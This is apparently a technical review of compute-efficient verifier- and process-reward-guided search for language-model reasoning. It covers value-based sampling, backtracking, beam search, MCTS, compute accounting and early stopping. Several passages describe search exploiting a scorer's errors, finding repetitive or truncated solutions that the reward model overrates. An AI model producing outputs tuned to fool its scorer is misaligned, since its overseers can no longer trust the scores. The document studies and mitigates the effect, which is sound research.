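If a scorer returned the exact value of every prefix, a program could use it to make a policy write only successful traces, often after trying just one or two candidates for each step. No real scorer is this accurate, but the ideal case shows where the savings come from and how quickly errors reduce them.

### Choosing steps by their value

The goal is to sample from the traces that the policy writes when it succeeds. Bayes's rule gives the probability of the next step among those traces. For a prefix s and a candidate step a,

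P(a | s, success) = π(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = π(a | s) × V(after) / V(before)

where π(a | s) is the policy's own probability for the step. The new probabilities sum to 1 because V(before) is the average of V(after) over the policy's next steps. Multiplying the formula over a whole trace makes the intermediate values cancel, since each appears once above the line and once below it. What remains is

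π(trace) × R / V(start)

Wrong traces have R = 0, so they never appear. Each correct trace's new probability is its original probability divided by the policy's success rate, so the correct traces appear in the same proportions as before.

GenPRM uses these same ratios to label steps. In the pen problem, reweighting makes the step about buying 13 boxes 1.42 times as likely and the arithmetic slip 0.35 times as likely. The slip keeps some probability because some traces recover from it and succeed.

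*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) contains an earlier and more general form of this result. The simplest way to apply it is rejection sampling: the policy proposes steps until one is accepted, and the program accepts each with probability proportional to V(after). *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of tries per step depends on the largest ratio V(after)/V(before) at any step. Without a scorer, the program must sample whole traces until one succeeds, which takes 1/V(start) traces on average. That number is the product of the ratios along a successful trace, so it can grow exponentially with length even if no single ratio exceeds 2.

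### A ten-step example

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each step has a 0.7 chance of staying on a winning path, and the policy never repairs a bad step. A trace then succeeds with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. Sampling whole traces therefore takes an average of about 35 attempts, or 354 steps, per success.

With k steps left, a prefix on a winning path has a value of 0.7ᵏ, and any other prefix has a value of 0. An exact scorer therefore rejects every bad step immediately, and the policy tries again from the same place. Each step takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 tries on average, so a success takes about 14 steps. Much of the saving comes from keeping the good prefix, because a program that dropped each trace at its first bad step and started from scratch would need about 115 steps.

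*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for strings of D random binary digits, where only the all-zero string counts as a success. Sampling whole strings takes 2ᴰ × D calls to the policy on average, and a perfect step scorer reduces this to 2D. For ten digits, that is a reduction from 10,240 calls to 20.

They also proved that some tasks are NP-hard (no known algorithm solves them quickly in general) even though a finished answer is easy to check. A perfect step scorer would make these tasks easy, so computing its scores must be hard. Rohatgi and colleagues likewise note that exact values are typically intractable to compute. Training a scorer does some of this computation in advance, but the resulting scores contain errors.

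If the scorer passes every good step but also one bad step in ten, the policy has a 0.70 chance on each try of writing a good step that passes and a 0.03 chance of writing a bad step that passes. An accepted step is therefore good with probability 0.70/0.73, or about 0.959. A ten-step trace succeeds about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰), and a thirty-step trace about 28%.

| | Ten steps | Thirty steps |
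|---|---|---|
| Steps per success, whole traces | 354 | 1.3 million |
| Steps per success, perfect scorer | 14 | 43 |
| Success rate per trace, imperfect scorer | 66% | 28% |
| Steps per success, imperfect scorer | 21 | 145 |

The imperfect scorer still saves an enormous amount of sampling if something else, such as a program's test suite, can recognise a correct answer. If the system has to submit its first finished trace, the success rate matters more. Keeping that rate at 66% over thirty steps would require a scorer that passes only about one in thirty bad steps.

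These figures assume that good steps always pass and that the policy never repairs bad ones. If the scorer also rejected one good step in five, the ten-step success rate would fall from 66% to 59%, and each trace would take about 17 steps instead of 14. False acceptances do more damage than false rejections, because a rejected good step usually requires only another try. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes the same asymmetry, in which a system that accepts incorrect reasoning can build on the error and amplify it. A policy that repairs its mistakes would lose fewer traces to false acceptances, but it would also succeed more often without a scorer, so the scorer would save less.

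### How small errors add up

The scorer in this example makes occasional large mistakes, but Rohatgi and colleagues show that a scorer whose values are always nearly right can also cause problems. In their first example, a policy writes a string by choosing each letter from a, b and c with equal probability, and the string succeeds if it contains no c. With exact values, the program would choose a and b equally often.

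If the scorer overrates every prefix ending in *a* by 10%, the program chooses *a* about 52.4% of the time. A string of 100 letters then contains 52.4 *a*'s on average instead of 50, a shift of about half a standard deviation. In a string of 10,000 letters, the average is 5,238 instead of 5,000, a shift of nearly five standard deviations, so the distribution of the program's strings barely overlaps with the ideal one. Measured in standard deviations, the shift grows with the square root of the length.

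However, all of these strings still succeed, because the scorer correctly gives a value of zero to any string containing a c. The error distorts the mix of answers, which matters when someone wants a varied set of test cases but not when any correct answer is enough.

In the second example, the policy writes random zeros and ones, and the reward favours ones, so the ideal output is about 73% ones. The scorer lags by one step, giving each prefix the value of the prefix before it. Its score is always within a factor of two of the true value, but every candidate for the next step gets the same score, so guidance has no effect and the output stays at 50% ones. A scorer that detects a mistake only from the steps that follow it would have a similar problem.

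Many search programs, such as beam search, keep the highest-scored prefixes instead of sampling in proportion to value. With exact values and answers that are either right or wrong, this works if the program can consider every next step. At least one next step always has a value as high as the current prefix, so the value never has to fall, and it ends at 1. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this method can fail when answers earn partial credit. Suppose one opening leads to a certain reward of 0.002 and another to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward of 1. The first has twice the value, so beam search drops the second. Sampling by value takes the second opening a third of the time, and exact values then guide it to the full reward. When values are inexact, picking the maximum also favours prefixes that the scorer overrates.

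### Backtracking at random

Late information is still useful if the program can go back. Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which treats all possible prefixes as a tree and moves around it at random. From any prefix, it can add a step or delete the last one. The weight for adding a step is the policy's probability for that step times the score of the longer prefix. The weight for deleting the last step is the score of the current prefix.

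Suppose the scorer gives a prefix 0.8, but the policy's possible next steps score only 0.2 on average. The program then goes back with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. The low scores of the next steps show that the prefix's score was too high.

Overrating a prefix makes the program enter it too often, but also makes it back out more often by the same factor. In the long run, these effects cancel at the finished traces, which appear in exactly the right proportions. This requires an exact check of the final answer. The proof also assumes that every score is within some fixed factor of the true value, and the program must run longer when that factor is larger.

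Backtracking is slow. With exact scores, the total weight for going forward equals the weight for going back, so the program is equally likely to move in either direction. Crossing H steps therefore takes on the order of H² moves, whereas ordinary guided generation with exact scores takes on the order of H. The program may also stop partway through a trace and have to run again, which raises the bound to about H³, although Rohatgi and colleagues describe a change that brings it back to about H². For traces of thousands of tokens, even H² moves would be impractical unless each step is a large block of text.

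VGB also has a weaker proven guarantee when scores are accurate only on average over successful traces and there is no exact final check. The bound on the number of moves then grows as H⁵. VGB is no longer guaranteed to produce traces in the right proportions, but it gives most successful traces a reasonable chance of appearing.

The experiments were small. On the letter task, VGB with a trained scorer came closer to the ideal mix than ordinary guided generation did, and the gap grew with length. When a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the ideal spread of test lengths better (an error of 70 against 92) and was about equal on two other measures. Most of the improvements required extra computation, and none of the tasks involved long mathematical reasoning.

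### Many prefixes at once

Particle filtering is an alternative that extends several prefixes in parallel. After each step, it tends to copy those whose scores rose and drop those whose scores fell. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved that this can also limit the damage from imperfect scores. Their method takes about H rounds, but the number of prefixes that guarantees a good match to the ideal distribution grows as H².

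With a perfect scorer, a version that adds rejection sampling needs only one prefix. If scores can be wrong by even a constant factor, any method that chooses prefixes without looking ahead needs more of them as the length H grows, though the proven minimum grows very slowly, at roughly log H / log log H.

Golowich and colleagues also tested particle filtering on competition mathematics, using a policy of about one billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter PRM that Zhang and colleagues had trained. With 32 prefixes, particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of 500 problems. They then made the PRM's scores more or less extreme on ten of the problems. More extreme scores often matched the ideal distribution less well but gave higher accuracy.

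They suggest this happens because extreme scores remove bad prefixes more effectively, while losing some kinds of correct solution. The theorems are about how faithfully a method reproduces all the successful traces, but a scorer is usually used to find just one, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. A poor match to the ideal distribution is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will fail to save compute.

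### What the guarantees require of a scorer

VGB's strongest guarantee requires scores to be within a constant factor of the true value on every prefix, including those with very low values. Ordinary training makes the average error small, which is much easier. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a scorer that returns 0 at the start is off by only 0.001 but gives no guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small absolute error is not, in general, enough for efficient sampling.

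It is also not enough for the ratio between scores and true values to be close to 1 on average over the policy's own traces. On a hard problem, nearly all of those traces fail, so a scorer can be badly wrong about the rare successful ones with little effect on the average. Hard problems are also the ones with the largest potential savings in the ten-step example.

The formulas also need the value under the policy that is writing the trace. A PRM trained on judgements of correctness or on another model's rollouts does not provide this. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) lists other known faults: PRMs can be miscalibrated, overestimate the quality of partial traces, and be exploited when a search optimises their scores too aggressively. The guarantees also assume that the error factor stays fixed as traces get longer, but a real PRM may become less accurate.

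Finally, these bounds count steps or moves and leave out the compute that the scorer uses to read each candidate.

### Whether final answers can replace step labels

Training a scorer also requires labels, and final answers take much less work to collect than step labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares the two in a standard model of reinforcement learning, where each step earns a reward and the rewards add up to a total for the trace. A learner receives every reward with step labels but only the total with outcome labels.

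Their method looks for a step-reward function whose sums best match the observed totals. They prove that using this function to predict a policy's average total gives an error of at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log M / n)

where n is the number of traces and M is the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the policy under evaluation makes some choice in some state more often than the policy that generated the data.

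A learned function can overrate one step by 0.2, underrate a later one by 0.2, and still match the total. But when many traces pass through the same state, with various beginnings and endings, an error stays hidden only if it is about the same for every beginning that leads to that state and every ending cancels it. An error in only one beginning would show up in the totals, because the same endings also follow other beginnings. Hidden errors therefore also cancel when a new policy combines the beginnings and endings differently.

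The proof requires the true reward function to be among the candidates and the data to cover the choices that matter. Under these conditions, outcome labels are as good as step labels up to a polynomial factor in H, the number of steps. This factor can be large because, for a fixed error, the bound on the number of traces grows as H³, which is 27,000 for thirty steps.

Language models fit the argument poorly because different traces rarely share a state. The state is all the text so far, so two traces that differ in their first word share no later state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the level of tokens, C measures how well the data cover whole traces. Rohatgi and colleagues expect it to be impractically large. Even in the ten-step example, a policy that wrote only the successful traces would write each of them 35 times as often as the original policy did. For thirty steps, the factor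 would be about 44,000. Standard guarantees for step labels also depend on C, so the comparison still holds, but when C is large, neither bound helps much in deciding how many labels to collect.

The equivalence also has exceptions. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) found near-equivalence for learners that collect their own data when coverage is good, but they also constructed a family of two-step problems where the gap is large. The reward in these problems depends on d features. A learner that receives step rewards needs roughly d² attempts, while one that receives only totals needs exponentially many, because totals can hide the simple structure of the reward function that step rewards let the learner exploit.

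These theorems bound the number of training examples needed, but not the computing time. Jia and colleagues assume that the learner finds the best-fitting reward function, which training a neural network does not guarantee. Chen and colleagues describe the optimisation in their main algorithm as computationally inefficient, though they give a simpler version for cases where each action has a fixed result, as adding a token to a text does. Step labels could therefore make a good scorer much easier to find, even where final answers contain enough information in principle. Jia and colleagues attribute any practical advantage of step labels to the limits of current algorithms.

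The equivalence covers learning to reach right answers, but not learning whether the reasoning is sound. If a trace reaches the right answer, a faulty step along the way does not lower a total based only on that answer.

Jia and colleagues also examine the common practice of using rollouts to turn final answers into step rewards. They prove that rewarding each step by its advantage, measured under any fixed policy, leaves the best policy unchanged. The advantages sum to R minus the starting value, so a policy can raise the total only by succeeding more often. Rewarding each step by the value after it can favour the wrong policy. For example, an incorrect trace with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 has a total reward of 1.8, higher than the 1.6 for a correct one with values of 0.3, 0.3 and 1.

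## Guided search at a fixed compute budget

The practical value of guided search depends on the total compute used by the policy and the scorer, and on how well a simpler method such as majority voting would do with the same compute.

### Beam search and tree search

Beam search extends several prefixes in parallel. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a typical version in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. The policy writes N opening steps, and the program then repeats three actions until the traces end:

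1. The scorer rates all N prefixes.
2. The program keeps the N/M prefixes with the highest scores and deletes the others.
3. The policy writes M different next steps for each remaining prefix, which brings the number back to N.

Suppose N = 4 and M = 2, and the policy has written four openings for the pen problem. Two round up to 13 boxes, and two multiply 12.5 boxes by $9. A good scorer rates the first two higher, so the program deletes the others and the policy continues each remaining prefix in two ways. Every round produces N steps, so the policy writes roughly as many tokens as it would for N separate traces. However, the finished traces share long passages, and a mistake in one of those passages affects every trace that contains it.

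Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds up a tree of prefixes over many rounds. In each round, the program walks down the tree to a promising prefix, has the policy add some next steps, completes one of them to a final answer, and scores the result. It then updates the average score of every prefix on the path. On the way down, a common rule is to take the branch with the highest

average score + c × √(ln n / nᵢ)

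where n is the number of visits to the current prefix, nᵢ is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. Suppose one branch has an average of 0.6 after eight visits and another has 0.5 after two. With c = 0.5, the totals are 0.87 and 1.04, so the program explores the second branch, which it knows less about.

MCTS can return to a prefix it had neglected, while beam search cannot return to one it has deleted. But each round of MCTS depends on the averages from earlier rounds, so the work is hard to run in parallel. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) lists this among the drawbacks of tree search and names compute and score quality as the two main bottlenecks of tree search.

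### What counts towards the budget

A fair budget includes every token the policy writes, even in prefixes that the program later deletes. It also includes the scorer's reading. A network with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token, whether it reads the token or writes it. If the scorer reads each trace once, a scored trace therefore costs

1 + (scorer's parameters / policy's parameters)

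times as much as an unscored one.

| Policy (parameters) | Scorer (parameters) | Cost of a scored trace, in unscored traces |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.1 |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 2.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 2.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 5.7 |

Majority voting uses no scorer, so it can sample more traces with the same compute. If a 7-billion-parameter scorer guides a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a budget of 64 traces, the fair comparison is a majority vote over about 365 traces.

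Published estimates can be far lower. Wang and colleagues estimate that their 1.5-billion-parameter value model uses 0.024% as much compute for scoring as a policy of the same size uses for generation. They count only one token per call to the scorer, with at most four calls per trace. But the scorer has to process every token in the trace, up to 16,384, so it does about as much arithmetic as the policy. It would do 2.5 times as much if it reprocessed the whole prefix at each call instead of storing its earlier results.

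Scoring adds much less to the waiting time than to the arithmetic, however, because a network can read thousands of tokens at once but has to write them one by one. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares token use with waiting time on 500 MATH problems. One long trace needed fewer tokens than majority voting over parallel traces, but the parallel traces could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. Beam search also runs in parallel, but the program has to pause after each block until the slowest prefix is ready and the scorer has rated them all. Frequent scoring therefore adds to the waiting time even when it uses few tokens. Most search experiments report only samples or tokens, not the time taken.

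The scorer only has to be trained once. Wang and colleagues generated the 30 billion tokens of training traces described earlier, then trained the scorer on 128 GPUs for a day. That many tokens would be enough to sample 256 traces for each of roughly 10,000 problems, so the scorer has to serve many users or many problems before it saves more compute than it took to build.

### An early saving that depended on difficulty

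Snell and colleagues tested search on 500 MATH problems with one of Google's PaLM 2 models. They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N could exploit its errors, probably because a different model had written the solutions in that dataset. They then trained a PRM on rollouts from their own policy, following *Math-Shepherd*, so its scores estimate value.

The paper calls its baseline best-of-N, but the method is weighted majority voting. The paper compares this baseline with beam search and lookahead search. In lookahead search, the policy writes up to k further steps before the scorer rates a prefix. This should make the ratings more accurate, but it multiplies the compute by k + 1.

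With few samples, beam search was clearly better than the baseline. Its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 samples, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same compute. Some solutions from beam and lookahead search ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues interpret these as signs of over-optimisation, meaning that the search had found text that the PRM scored too highly.

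They also sorted the problems into five equal groups by the policy's success rate. In the two easiest groups, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew. In the next two, it consistently beat the baseline, and in the hardest group no method made much progress. They think this is because the scorer is mostly right about easy problems, so more search only amplifies its errors. On harder problems, the policy seldom finds the right path without help.

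Based on this pattern, Snell and colleagues picked the best search method for each difficulty group, using separate problems to choose and to test. With 16 samples, this approach nearly matched the baseline with 64, which is the source of the widely quoted fourfold reduction in compute. However, they measured difficulty by drawing 2,048 samples for every problem, 128 times the budget of 16. They acknowledge leaving this compute out of their comparison, and point out that a real system could reuse such samples in the search itself. The fourfold figure is best read as the benefit of knowing a problem's difficulty without using compute to measure it. The baseline also uses the scorer, and plain majority voting would take less compute.

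*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar loss of advantage at larger budgets, but the opposite effect of difficulty. Guided search started ahead of repeated sampling and lost its lead as the number of samples rose to 16, and the loss was worse on hard problems and on problems unlike the training data. Difficulty probably both helps and hurts guided search, because a policy that rarely succeeds has more to gain from guidance but also produces more bad prefixes, any of which the scorer might rate too highly. Which effect is larger then depends on how reliable the scorer is on hard problems, and Snell and colleagues had trained theirs on their own policy's rollouts.

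### A gain on long chains of thought

Value-Guided Search, which Wang and colleagues developed for long chains of thought, shows the clearest gain for search over majority voting. Their value model scores each trace after every block of 4,096 tokens, so even the longest trace goes through only four rounds. The search generates two continuations of each surviving prefix, and a weighted vote chooses among the finished traces. At larger budgets, several separate searches run in parallel, which keeps the traces more varied.

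The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two American school competitions, AIME and HMMT, with 30 problems per contest. The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that answers 19.4% of the problems correctly with a single trace. The table gives its average accuracy for four scorers with a budget of 256 generations. Majority voting over 256 traces reached 39.7%.

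| Scorer | Parameters | Weighted voting (%) | Guided search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1.5 billion | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Reward model trained on pairs of traces from the same data | 1.5 billion | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 7 billion | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' PRM | 7 billion | 39.8 | 40.2 |

Guided search with the value model beat majority voting by 6.0 points. Weighting the votes, which requires no search, accounted for 3.5 of those points. Search added the other 2.5, or three problems out of 120. The standard deviations were 1.0 point for search and 1.4 for weighted voting, so this table alone is only moderate evidence that search improves on weighted voting.

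In a separate control experiment, Wang and colleagues ran the same search but picked the blocks at random, keeping the weighted vote at the end. Accuracy was lower across the budgets they tried. When half of the parallel searches used the scores and half chose at random, accuracy was roughly in between. The scores were therefore useful while the traces were still unfinished.

Weighted voting and guided search both need the scorer to read all the generated text, so comparing them is fair in terms of compute. Majority voting doesn't use the scorer, so it should have had about 512 traces for the same compute. The extra traces would probably not have closed the six-point gap, because the accuracy of majority voting tends to level off. Counting the scorer's compute matters more for the claimed savings. Wang and colleagues report that guided search matched the accuracy of majority voting with a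 much smaller budget, but with this policy, guided search saves compute only if it needs fewer than half as many generations.

They tuned the search on the 2024 AIME, trying block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three budgets tested, and accuracy fell with smaller blocks. One likely reason is that two 16-token continuations barely differ, so choosing between them makes little difference. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) reports that even whole candidate steps are often near-duplicates, and that giving every prefix the same number of candidates wastes compute. Choosing more often also gives the scorer more chances to make a mistake.

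The 4,096 figure may not suit other settings. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the best interval between scores changes with the policy, task difficulty and budget. Tuning on the 2024 AIME does not seem to have inflated the result, since the gain over majority voting was only 1.0 point on that contest and between 7.0 and 8.5 points on the other three.

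Guided search also produced shorter traces, averaging 11,219 tokens compared with 12,793 for the unguided policy. Up to half of the unguided traces hit the length limit, often before reaching an answer. The value model learned to score unfinished traces as failures, which would explain why it gives higher scores to blocks that make steady progress.

The same value model gave smaller gains with the largest policy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and 128 generations, search scored 56.4% and majority voting 50.5%. With 14 billion parameters and 64 generations, the scores were 61.0% and 59.6%. On the 2025 AIME, search with this larger policy scored more than seven points below majority voting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger policy's traces differ too much from the ones their value model learned from.

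In their results, a single trace from the 14-billion-parameter policy was correct 49.8% of the time, more often than guided search with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 256 generations. The single trace needed about 1/27 of the arithmetic, or 1/55 if the scorer's compute is included. Search with a small policy still makes sense on a device that cannot hold a larger one, or when no better model is available. Snell and colleagues judged small models more favourably, at least for easier problems, but their budget also included the compute for training the policy, which is much higher for a large model.

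### No gain on short solutions

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) reached a negative conclusion in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*. They tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 23 problem sets, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to the AIME. Zhang and colleagues' PRM, which is the same size, scored every step of the solutions, which averaged about ten steps.

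| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 8 traces | 71.4 | 82 |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7 | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6 | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2 | 187 |
| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 71.9 | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2 | 894 |

Beam search generated 2.6 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and MCTS 11 times as many, but neither achieved higher average accuracy. The accuracy differences among the three methods were not statistically significant. A comparison at equal compute would be even less favourable to beam search and MCTS.

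Greedy search with six candidates matched majority voting with a third fewer tokens, but it used more compute. The PRM is as large as the policy and has to process every candidate, which doubles the search's compute from the equivalent of 56 million tokens to 112 million, compared with 82 million for majority voting.

One very bad result lowers the average for MCTS. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, it scored 31.7%, while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without this set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. MCTS had the best result on six of the 23 sets, more than any other method, but it beat best-of-8 on only ten and did worse on eleven. Since it used 11 times as much compute, there is little efficiency case for it.

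Cinquin and colleagues attribute the failure to the PRM. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but about 0.37 ten steps earlier, which they take as a sign that the PRM is less reliable on early steps.

Some decline is unavoidable, however, because the outcome is still open at that point. If a scorer returned the exact value V of every prefix, its correlation with the final reward R would be

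√(variance of V / variance of R)

Suppose half of all early prefixes have a value of 0.3 and the other half 0.7. The variance of V is then 0.04 and the variance of R is 0.25, so even an exact scorer's correlation with R would be only 0.4. The early correlation of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence against the PRM. The correlation of 0.5 near the end is stronger evidence, because an exact scorer's correlation would be close to 1 by then.

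Other evidence also suggests that the scorer was the bottleneck. At least one of the eight traces was correct for 79.8% of the problems, but the PRM selected a correct one for only 72.7%. Sampling more candidates per step did not help greedy search either. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that decides how many candidates to sample at each step. It keeps sampling as long as the expected improvement over the best score so far exceeds a fixed penalty per sample. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.02, it stops when it finds a candidate that scores at least 0.8. This rule gives the best possible tradeoff between a high score and few samples if the distribution of scores is known, but in practice the method has to estimate it. Finding higher scores did not lead to more correct answers, as the two versions of the method reached 70.5% and 71.4%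 accuracy.

### Why the two results differ

Differences between scorers explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues tested the same PRM as Cinquin and colleagues and also found that using it to guide search gained almost nothing (40.2% compared with 39.8%). Replacing it with the value model, which is less than a quarter of its size, raised the result to 45.7%. The PRM learned mainly whether steps are correct, while the value model learned how likely a prefix is to succeed, which is the quantity search needs.

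The kind of trace a model is trained on seems to matter at least as much as whether its labels measure correctness or value. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM, like the value model, learned from rollouts, but it was trained only on short solutions by other models, and search added only 0.4 points to its result. The reward model trained on pairs of traces was not trained to rate unfinished reasoning, but its data came from the same collection as the value model's, and search added 1.7 points.

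The benefit of search also depends on how the final answer is chosen. Wang and colleagues found no benefit when they took the single highest-scored trace, and saw one only with a weighted vote. After several rounds of selection by score, the surviving traces are likely to include some whose scores are too high, and picking the top score repeats the same error. A vote relies less on the scores. *KARL* (2026), which applies Value-Guided Search to questions that require searching through documents, also found that weighted voting did better than majority voting and that best-of-N was weaker. All three methods chose among the results of guided searches, so this comparison supports weighting votes by score but does not show whether the search itself helped.

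The policies also differed in how much a better choice among their traces could improve on majority voting. At least one of 256 traces was correct on 63.9% of the contest problems, 24 points above majority voting. In the study of 23 problem sets, the gap was about eight points with eight traces, so even a perfect choice could have gained little.

### How search exploits a scorer's errors

Beam search keeps the highest-scoring prefixes, which favours those that the scorer overrates. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this effect in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a prefix viable if some continuation reaches the right answer, and model each score as the true value plus a bias and random noise.

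A scorer that is good at comparing two prefixes can still be poor at picking the best from a large pool. Suppose viable prefixes score higher than bad ones on average, by two standard deviations of the scorer's noise. When one viable prefix is compared with one bad one, the bad one scores higher only about 8% of the time. When the pool contains one viable prefix and 15 bad ones, a bad one scores highest about 40% of the time, and with 63 bad ones this rises to about 62%.

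This problem is most serious when the policy is weak, because few of its candidates are viable. A larger pool can still lower the failure rate. If the pool grew from 16 to 64 and the number of viable prefixes grew from one to four, the failure rate would fall from 40% to about 20%. Independent noise alone therefore does not explain why Snell and colleagues saw accuracy fall at large budgets. A shared error would explain it better. If the scorer overrates all solutions of a certain kind, such as very short ones, a larger search will find more of them.

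As in the earlier ten-step example, these errors build up over a trace unless the policy can repair its mistakes. Keeping several prefixes helps, because a selection step then goes wrong only if every prefix it keeps is bad.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, assumes that the scorer makes similar errors on similar prefixes. From the candidates, it keeps the set of m prefixes that maximises

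sum of the scores − B × √(sum of Kᵢⱼ over all pairs i, j in the set)

Kᵢⱼ measures how similar two prefixes are, from 0 to 1, using the PRM's internal representations. The sum includes each prefix paired with itself, for which K is 1. B sets how much the program discounts the scores for possible error. Under the paper's assumption, the subtracted term is the largest total error the set could contain, so the program picks the set with the highest total score in the worst case.

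For example, suppose prefixes X and Y score 0.90 and 0.88 and are near-duplicates, with a similarity of 0.95. Prefix Z scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.10 to X. Ordinary beam search with two places keeps X and Y. With B = 0.3, maximin search values that pair at 1.78 − 0.3 × √3.9, or 1.19, and values X and Z at 1.70 − 0.3 × √2.2, or 1.26. It therefore keeps X and Z, so one error is less likely to ruin both prefixes.

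Joo and Klabjan tested the method with two small policies, a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, four sets of mathematics problems and two budgets. The method was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 combinations and added only 0.27% to the running time of beam search with 16 prefixes. They report an average relative gain of 17–35% over PRM-guided beam search, but the accuracies they list give average gains of about 3–28%, depending on the policy and budget. Most of the gain comes from two AIME sets of 30 problems, where a rise in accuracy from 4.4% to 8.9% is a relative gain of about 100%.

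GSM8K and the MATH problems are much larger sets, so their results are less noisy. Averaged over both sets, policies and budgets, maximin search was 1.9 percentage points better than beam search and 1.6 points better than best-of-N. Ordinary beam search was slightly worse than best-of-N. In a separate test on 100 MATH problems, adding strong random noise to the scores cut the accuracy of beam search by 12.7% and that of maximin search by 1.4%, in relative terms. Maximin search does seem less sensitive to bad scores. However, the experiments did not include majority voting, so they do not show whether maximin search is worth the compute needed to run a scorer.

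### When written checks cost more than extra samples

Generative scorers are often more accurate than those that return only a number, but they have to write their checks token by token. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) measured whether the accuracy justifies the cost in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. Their scorer judges complete solutions, and the same language model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, serves as both policy and scorer. If the policy writes S solutions and the scorer checks each one V times, the total cost, in units of one solution, is

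S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. The fine-tuned scorers wrote checks about twice as long as the solutions, so λ = 2.

A solution with one check then takes as much compute as three unchecked solutions, and a solution with 32 checks takes as much as 65. To break even, best-of-N with 32 checks has to match the accuracy of majority voting with 1/65 as many solutions. In a test on MATH problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it needed a quarter as many. A graph of accuracy against the number of solutions would show a fourfold saving, but with the checks included, best-of-N used about 16 times as much compute as majority voting.

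Singhi and colleagues also varied the number of checks and compared methods at equal total compute. The table shows how much more compute best-of-N with the generative scorer needed than majority voting did.

| Policy | Test | Compute to match majority voting | Largest gain reported | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen, 7 billion | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
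| Llama, 70 billion | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ, 32 billion | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama, 8 billion | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |

Majority voting was the better choice at low budgets in every case. With the smaller Llama model, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and checking became a good use of extra compute only beyond that point. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer is often in the minority and adding more votes doesn't change the outcome. The test sets were small, with 128 MATH problems and 30 for each AIME, so a gain of two or three per cent is at most a few problems.

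Better scorers shift the break-even point. A fine-tuned scorer matched the accuracy of the same model with only a prompt while using up to 16 times less compute. Singhi and colleagues also found that the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution as the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, a system should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

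The same compute formula applies to a search guided by a generative PRM, if λ counts all the checking for one trace. If a 500-token solution has ten steps and the PRM writes a 100-token check after each one, checking adds 1,000 tokens, so λ is again 2. To be as efficient as majority voting, the search then has to match its accuracy with a third as many traces, or fewer still if the PRM checks each step more than once.

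## Stopping and dropping traces early

A score can also save compute without any search. Partway through a trace, a program can use the score to stop reasoning and take the current answer, abandon the trace, or decide how many traces to generate for the problem. Beam search also drops prefixes, but it uses the freed compute to branch from the remaining ones. The methods below mostly reduce the total number of tokens generated.

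### Three decisions and their costs

Each decision balances a higher chance of a right answer against the extra tokens needed. Suppose 1,000 tokens are worth generating only if they raise that chance by at least one percentage point, so the penalty λ is 0.00001 per token. The policy's traces are 10,000 tokens long, and 40% of them are correct.

The program should end the reasoning when

chance that the current answer is right ≥ chance after continuing − λ × extra tokens

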